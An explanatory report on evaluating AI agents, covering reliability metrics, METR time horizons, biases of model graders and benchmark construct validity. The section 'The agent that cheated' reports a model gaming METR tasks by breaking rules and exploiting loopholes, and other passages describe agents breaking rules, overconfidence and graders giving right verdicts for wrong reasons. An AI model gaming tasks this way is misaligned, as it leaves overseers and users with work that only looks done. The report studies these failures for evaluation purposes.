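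On the 26 sound tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, though charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues also found that all the agents were badly overconfident. For most of them, stated confidence predicted which tasks they had completed correctly no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The test was very small, so a single task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

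### Twelve measures of an agent

Rabanser and colleagues drew their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | Measure | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether the agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
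| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay the same |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much survives changes such as a new date format |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much survives when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
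| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides τ-bench they used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that people find simple but that take several steps, such as searching the web and then reading a spreadsheet. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, adding the typos and abbreviations that real users type. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether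 the agent had broken any rules.

### Scoring consistency

If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from accuracy.

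Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 60% on 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 60 tasks and fails the other 40, so it scores 1 for consistency. The second has a 60% chance of completing each task on every attempt, so it scores 0.04. A company could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do and assign the rest to people, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second.

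With only five runs, luck raises the consistency score. An agent that succeeds half the time will occasionally succeed or fail in all five runs, so its score would average 0.20 instead of 0.

The first version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, reported scores from 30% to 75%, which were in effect the shares of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* uses the corrected formula and gives scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Readers who compare the two ranges could mistake the effect of the new formula for an improvement in the agents.

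### Did dependability improve?

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers measure predictability as 1 minus the Brier score. The table shows five of the 15 agents on the tracker, which averages results from both benchmarks.

| Overall rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Predictability | Robustness |
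|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where, according to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

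The size of the gap depends partly on the scales. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve. The gap looks smaller when measured as distance from a perfect score. Between the worst and best agents, the failure rate falls by about three-quarters (from 83.3% to 20.0%), and the shortfall in reliability falls by a little over half (from 0.31 to 0.13).

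However, some of the gain in reliability only reflects higher accuracy. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would have a predictability score of 0.32 if it completed 16.7% of its tasks and 0.83 if it completed 80%, although its confidence would be no better at separating successes from failures. The most accurate agent on the tracker has a discrimination score of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which of its work to check.

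Thirteen of the 15 agents scored 0.92 or more for coping with faults, but this is weak evidence that they could cope with a long outage. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the surrounding software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would end in a fault that reached the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

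The agents differed more when their instructions were reworded, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. They tended to use the same types of action on each run (0.77 to 0.90) but in a different order (0.58 to 0.78), which makes their work harder to audit. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

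Accuracy alone can make an agent dependable, since an agent that never failed would be consistent, but the accuracy must be very high. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. An agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day makes 100 mistakes a day at 99% accuracy, and one mistake every ten days at 99.999%.

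They also acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is a reasonable guess, but two years of data aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

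### When one task in a hundred ends in disaster

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety from the frequency and the severity of violations:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. An agent that wipes a customer's records in 1% of tasks and otherwise follows the rules has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. An agent that commits a low-level violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, since 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 is also 0.99, but few companies would regard the two as equally safe.

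This is why the researchers leave safety out of the overall average and recommend treating it as a hard limit. If they had included it as a fourth dimension, wiping the records of one customer in 100 would have lowered an agent's overall score by only 0.0025. Rounding can hide violations too. The agent with 80.0% accuracy has a safety score of 1.00 on the tracker but broke a rule in about 1% of tasks.

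The severity weights are also debatable, because they make the worst harm only four times as bad as a minor one. Losing a company's database could cost thousands of times as much as a small overcharge. An evaluator who knows the likely costs could use them as weights, though the result would apply only to that company.

Small tests may miss rare disasters. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of causing severe harm each time it attempted a task, running 26 tasks five times each would still have a 27% chance of revealing no severe harm (0.99¹³⁰). The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate too low for a benchmark to confirm. For harm this serious, limiting what an agent can do, for instance by withholding permission to delete records, protects better than a good test score.

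### Are equal weights defensible?

Consistency, predictability and robustness each count for a third of the overall score. Consistency is an equal average of outcomes, actions and resources, so whether an agent succeeds every time makes up one-ninth of the total. Whether it uses the same resources every time counts just as much, even though a customer who has been wrongly refused a refund cares only about the outcome.

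Different weights can change the ranking. Suppose a company cares only about outcome consistency, predictability and robustness to rewording, and weights them equally. The tracker's top-ranked agent would then score 0.84 and drop to third, behind the agents now ranked second and third, which would score 0.86 and 0.85.

Equal weights are still a reasonable default for following the whole field, because any other choice would assume a particular use. The researchers also chose their measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick ones that suited their conclusion. They advise users to change the weights or leave out measures that don't fit the job. A user might leave out consistency for a brainstorming assistant, for example, because one that produced the same ideas every time wouldn't be much help.

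A drawback of choosing an agent by its average score is that strengths can make up for weaknesses. The seventh-ranked agent has the lowest outcome consistency of all 15, but its robustness of 0.99 helps lift it into the top half. A buyer could avoid this by setting a minimum for each measure the job depends on. The minimum should be higher when no person reviews the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a programmer, who can reject its suggestions, but a poor choice for running a database overnight.

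### How long a task can an agent handle?

METR, a nonprofit, measures how an agent's success rate changes with the length of the task, meaning the time a person would need to do it. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running.

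The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90% and about 7 seconds at 99%. These last two figures are extrapolations, but they show that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what work someone could safely leave to the model.

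The choice of success rate can also reverse a ranking. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, well below that of Opus 4.5. But at 80%, the OpenAI model was slightly ahead, with 32 minutes. Both comparisons are uncertain, since the plausible range for the OpenAI model's 50% horizon was 75 to 350 minutes.

Part of the uncertainty came from a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the strongest models more precise.

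Even an 80% horizon doesn't show whether the model completes the same tasks on every run. It also counts a program that merely doesn't work and one that destroys data as equal failures.

### The agent that cheated

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how much a horizon can depend on the scoring rules. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways, which R&D World reports.

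| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The middle estimate, which leaves them out, therefore has a very wide range, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement of what the model can do.

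The best way to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The usual rule, counting it as failure, may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. But the rule is sound for evaluating dependability. Someone who delegates a week's work needs it done within the rules, and an attempt that only looks successful can do more damage than an obvious failure, because nobody goes back to fix it.

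### Recovery from failure

An agent's failures do less damage if someone can catch and reverse them in time. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore adds recoverability to the four dimensions used at Princeton. It also adds governability, which is whether people can audit and restrict an agent's decisions over time. An evaluator can measure recoverability by recording how long it takes to detect a failure, how long it takes to repair it, and how often attempts to undo it succeed.

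Dependability is a property of the whole system, not only of the model. Suppose two companies use the same agent, which issues a wrong refund once in every 1,000 requests. The first company pays each refund immediately. The second holds each payment for an hour while a separate program checks it, and this catches 90% of the mistakes. The second company's customers receive a wrong refund only once in 10,000 requests, even though its agent is no more accurate.

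How much a second agent's check helps depends on whether the two agents make independent mistakes. If each misses 5% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same error only 0.25% of the time. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their error rates would make the pair look much safer than it is. They recommend placing an agent's actions behind a separate gate that the agent can't alter or switch off. The gate could log a minor risk, ask a person to confirm a larger one, and block anything clearly forbidden.

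They also count it as a success when an agent recognizes that it lacks the information to continue and hands the task to a person, which is an agent's equivalent of answering "I don't know".

### Evidence from operation

Tests before release can't cover every situation an agent will meet, so engineers also record failures during use. A count of failures means little without exposure, the amount of use during which they occurred. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Companies had to report each time a car left autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement.

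| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had by far the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were statistically clear, while the changes at Waymo and Zoox were too small to distinguish from no change. A disengagement isn't a crash, and these figures omit cars that behave dangerously without leaving autonomous mode.

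For an agent, exposure could be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues found no public dataset that links agents' failures in ordinary use to such a measure. Incident registries help engineers learn how agents fail, but they can't show how often agents fail or whether agents are improving, because ten reported deletions could come from a thousand tasks or a billion.

Evidence from operation also goes out of date when a company changes the agent's model, prompt, tools or permissions, because it was collected on a different system. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting each change, retesting the parts it affects, and comparing failure rates before and after.

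## Whether the grader can be trusted

Rabanser and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to decide whether an agent had broken any rules, so a mistake by GPT-4o could change the agent's safety score. Graders can be people, language models, or programs that check answers by fixed rules. A program can compare a number with an answer key, run a model's code through a set of tests, or check that an agent left a database in the right state. Programs are fast, cheap to run, and apply the same rules to every answer, but they work only when someone can specify the right result in advance.

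Many requests have no single right answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to write an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Thousands of very different posts would be acceptable, so an answer key or a word-overlap score isn't much use. People can judge the posts, but human grading is slow and expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed scores for 2,000 answers. By their estimate, having three people rate each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, but two model graders did the work for $77.81.

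### How a model grader works

A model grader receives a prompt containing the criteria and the output to judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used this method to compare answers to 620 questions from practising doctors. Each prompt contained five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, along with the question and eight models' answers, in random order and without the models' names. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 5 on every criterion and ranked all eight from best to worst. Ansari and colleagues then averaged the scores and ranks over all the questions and eight different graders.

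Evaluators can show the grader one answer at a time and ask for a score, or show it two and ask which is better. Comparing pairs can reveal small differences that single scores miss, but the number of judgments grows quickly as models are added. Eight models form 28 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 56 judgments per question, compared with eight for single scores.

Model grading became popular largely because of early evidence that it matched human preferences. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The answers came from models ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge.

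### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a grader's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked graders to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of openly available models from 2024. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons overall and in 78.8% for Google's Gemma 2.

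Random variation can't explain verdicts that conflict more than 50% of the time when the order is swapped. If a grader picks a given answer with probability p regardless of order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. If it instead picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, they will differ with probability q² + (1 − q)². A q of 0.88 gives Gemma's rate. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it would turn almost four-fifths of Gemma's comparisons into ties.

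Graders also tend to prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made them longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Ansari and colleagues' graders included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but doubling an answer's length still went with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Some of this preference may be deserved, because longer answers can be more complete. But graders also seem to confuse length with wordiness. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model graders' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

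Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that often ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer. The differences below are their figures, and the average ranks are calculated from their results.

| Grader | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Difference |
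|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. However, the size of this bias is not a fair way to rank the graders, because some had less room to raise their own answers. The other models already placed Opus's answers about second, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it nearly always did.

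Graders favored their own answers even when the names of the models that wrote them were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Familiar style is a more likely cause. Awuni and colleagues found that answers from each model family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in the same family than from the other graders. Graders also assigned about twice the probability to the tokens in answers from their own family, so the text had a lower perplexity for them. Controlling for perplexity reduced the family effect by 61%, although this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

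Some models appear to be biased against their own answers. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both orders 19.3% of the time, compared with 42.2% for a given answer in similar pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat showed the opposite pattern, with figures of 74.1% and 43.4%. This method depends on GPT-5 and Gemini being right that the answers were about equally good. Ansari and colleagues' approach has a similar weakness, since it treats the other models' average judgment as neutral, and doctors had not finished checking the answers.

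### Cohen's kappa

A percentage of agreement with people can make a poor grader look good if most answers deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label. Suppose people label 90 of 100 answers safe and 10 harmful, and three model graders each match 90 of those labels.

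| Grader | Answers marked harmful | Harmful answers caught | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 10 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| C | 20 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 74% | 0.62 |

For grader B, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Grader A calls everything safe, so it can't find harmful answers, yet its 90% agreement is higher than the figure that made GPT-4 appear as reliable as a person.

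Awuni and colleagues had two experts compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The experts agreed on 66.5% of the pairs (kappa = 0.48). On those pairs, the panel of model graders matched the experts 57.1% of the time. Always giving the experts' most common verdict would have matched them 42.1% of the time.

### Consistent but wrong

A grader can also look reliable because it keeps giving the same score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small graders that run on a local computer. A version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, gave three answers to each of 100 questions covering facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each grader scored every answer three times using the same rubric, a written guide to what each range of scores means.

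| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average gap from people's score, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overscoring, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama was the more consistent of the two graders but the less accurate. Its mathematics scores barely correlated with people's (0.03), and running it more often wouldn't have helped, because it repeated the same mistakes. Agreement between the two graders wasn't a good sign of accuracy either, since their scores correlated more closely with each other (0.53) than with people's.

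Both graders are old and small, so these figures are weak evidence about leading models. The low correlations may also be partly due to GPT-2. If nearly all its answers were bad, their scores would have covered a narrow range, and even a decent grader would have had trouble ranking them. A narrow range wouldn't explain the overscoring by 23 points, though.

### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

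Developers also use graders to train models. A reward model is a grader whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders that pick the same answer as people do so for the same reasons.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips, including the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. Experts preferred response B, although it left out playing in advance, because response A omitted the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3's explanation included three of the experts' four points, missing only A's hashtags. o3-mini's explanation cited B's emoji and clear labels, and matched none of the experts' points.

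Wang and colleagues measured graders' rationale consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that a grader also finds. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' written explanations into separate points. Each grader listed a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before its verdict, and another model matched these with the experts' points, using each reason only once. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

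In one experiment, rewarding a grader only for the right verdict made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded the grader for giving the experts' reasons, its rationale consistency rose to 37.2%. They then trained a chatbot with each kind of grader. It scored 62.0% on creative writing with the grader rewarded only for verdicts and 69.1% with the grader also rewarded for reasons, which suggests that the reasons matter in practice.

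A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a grader's reasons were bad, because a grader may notice a real fault that the experts missed, and one limited to five reasons can't match all seven points in the longest lists. A written reason also may not reflect what led to the verdict, as with any chain of thought. Wang and colleagues describe right verdicts with wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment", but their results don't show intent to deceive, since a grader that has learned that tidy answers usually win would behave the same way.

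### How good is the human standard?

All these comparisons treat human judgments as correct, but people often disagree. Wang and colleagues had three people judge each of 350 pairs of creative writing, then discarded the 143 pairs on which they differed. This gives a clear answer key but removes the cases where it matters most that a grader can accept either answer. If 55 out of 100 people prefer one poem and 45 prefer the other, choosing the second isn't a mistake in the way that approving a wrong sum is.

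Some disagreement comes from careless work. Awuni and colleagues started with three annotators, but one left no notes and had a kappa of only 0.14 to 0.18 with each of the other two. They excluded this annotator under rules they had set in advance. Without such rules, researchers could drop whichever annotator disagreed with their conclusion.

Raters also need to know enough to spot errors. Petrov and colleagues used graders with olympiad experience because a flawed proof can look convincing to anyone else, but public preference votes have no such requirement. In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertively models wrote their answers and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. A model grader that matched these people perfectly would miss the same errors, so for factual work it is better to compare model graders with experts who have checked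 the claims.

### Which remedies work

Detailed criteria did little to reduce self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study. Self-preference was 1.22 places with the five criteria and 1.26 when graders were asked only to rank answers by overall quality. Yang and colleagues had graders choose between two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then took the majority. This reduced strong self-preference by an average of 31.5% compared with scoring each answer alone, but the gain may have come partly from comparing the answers side by side rather than from judging each criterion separately.

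Giving the grader a reference answer helps when a question has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems alone, but the answers it was grading misled it. The failures fell to six when it reasoned step by step first, and to three when it had a reference solution. References work best for short answers, such as those in Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions. They were not enough for olympiad proofs, where o3-mini greatly overrated its own work.

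Another remedy is a panel of different models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed this, and reported that panels of smaller models did better than one large grader. But a panel's members must make different mistakes for their votes to add much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on entailment questions that 100 people had each labelled. The number of independent votes that a panel of k graders is worth is roughly:

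effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between two graders' errors, r, was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent graders would be expected to all be wrong on less than one.

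On one dataset, the panel of graders was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. This comparison slightly favors the single grader, because Kohli could identify the best one only after checking the answers against human labels. The choice of members also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one grader from the same model family as one of the two candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

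The most dependable remedy is to check a sample of the grader's verdicts against human labels and correct for its errors. Suppose a grader passes 80% of a model's answers. On the sample, people confirm 90% of the passes but decide that 20% of the failures should have passed. The corrected pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. An evaluator needs a separate sample for each model, since a grader that favours its own answers will make different errors on those than on other models' answers. Yang and colleagues cite work by Hashemi and others in which adjusting a rubric-based grader to human judgments halved its prediction error.

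### When the model is better than its grader

A grader may fail to recognize a correct answer to a problem it can't solve. If it solves 60% of a set of problems and accepts only answers that match its own, a perfect model would score 60% and a copy of the grader would score 100%.

Real graders do more than compare answers, but they still make many errors on hard questions. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a grader chooses between two answers to a difficult question, only one of which is correct. A grader based on GPT-4o scored 56.6%, not much better than guessing. Wang and colleagues' trained grader reached 82.0%, but a grader that picks the wrong answer almost one time in five is poorly suited to ranking two leading models whose accuracy differs by two points.

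Evaluators can use human labels to correct a weak grader, but they still need many of them. According to Kohli, a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues shows that if a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. An evaluator who would need experts to check 1,000 answers without a model grader would still need them to check at least 500 with such a grader.

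A grader doesn't need to match the model's ability if checking an answer is easier than finding it. A simple program can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took enormous effort. Programs can similarly test computer code and check formal proofs. They can't check a medical treatment plan or a legal strategy this easily, so evaluators still need experts to judge it and may have to wait to see how it turns out.

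## Whether a score supports the claim

A score may not support the claim people base on it, even when the grader makes no mistakes. For example, if a company reports that its model solved 80% of the problems in a coding test, a buyer may conclude that the model can do most of a programmer's work. Construct validity is the extent to which a score is evidence about the quality, or construct, that the test is meant to measure. Nobody can directly observe a construct such as programming ability or reasoning, so an evaluator has to justify the step from the score to the claim.

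SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI introduced in August 2024, shows how many things can go wrong when a score is used to support a claim. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the test works. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue, such as a reported bug, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, then changes the code. A program runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code but should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

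### Evidence for validity

Content validity is how well a test's questions cover what the test is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified covers repairs to established Python projects, but not other programming languages, the design of new systems, or finding out what a client wants. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can fix reported bugs in Python projects than that it can do a software engineer's job.

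Predictive validity is how well a score predicts results outside the test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared SWE-bench results with the judgment of four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers reviewed the original human fixes and changes by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR concluded that maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

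The four maintainers came from three of the 12 projects and covered only 95 of the 500 problems, though METR found that the sample's pass rates were representative. A rejected change may still be useful, since a maintainer may want a tidier version of a correct fix. But a company that plans to accept a model's changes without review can't assume that the score is the share of changes it will be able to use.

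A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different constructs. If models that do well on SWE-bench Verified also do well on other coding tests, that supports the claim that they all measure coding ability. But if the coding scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a history quiz, the coding tests may only measure each model's general ability.

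### A review of 445 benchmarks

Researchers who publish benchmarks often provide little of this evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
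| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Relying on exact match limits what a benchmark can measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, makes a similar point about all automatic grading. Evaluators who automate may drift towards measuring qualities that a machine can score easily instead of the one they care about.

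Convenience also affects the choice of questions. At least 27% of the benchmarks drew partly on readily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Two reviewers independently assessed each article in a sample of 46, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a variant of kappa. On a question with two possible answers, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8%, because it is easier to check whether an article reports error bars than whether a definition is contested. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

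Bean and colleagues applied their own criteria to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its creators presented it as a test of reasoning, but it also tests reading and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much each problem demands of each skill, and letting the model answer with an expression, such as 44 + 58 + 88, that a program then works out. They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of how well models solve school mathematics questions, but that its link to logical reasoning in general needs a better explanation.

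### Estimating an ability from many scores

If every benchmark has faults, an evaluator may learn more from many of them together. Psychologists do this with survey questions, using a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one model's scores on several tests, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and e is error. The weights in L show how strongly each test depends on each ability. Two coding tests have convergent validity if both have large weights on the same ability, and discriminant validity if a history quiz has a much smaller weight on that ability.

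Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this works badly for language models because larger ones tend to do better at everything. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, with a single general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Such a factor may mostly reflect the models' size.

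Suppose two coding tests have a correlation of 0.90 with each other and 0.75 with a history quiz, and all three have a correlation of 0.85 with size. The coding tests don't look very distinct from the quiz. But among models of the same size, the correlation between the coding tests would be about 0.64, and their correlation with the quiz only about 0.10:

correlation at equal size = (r − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²)

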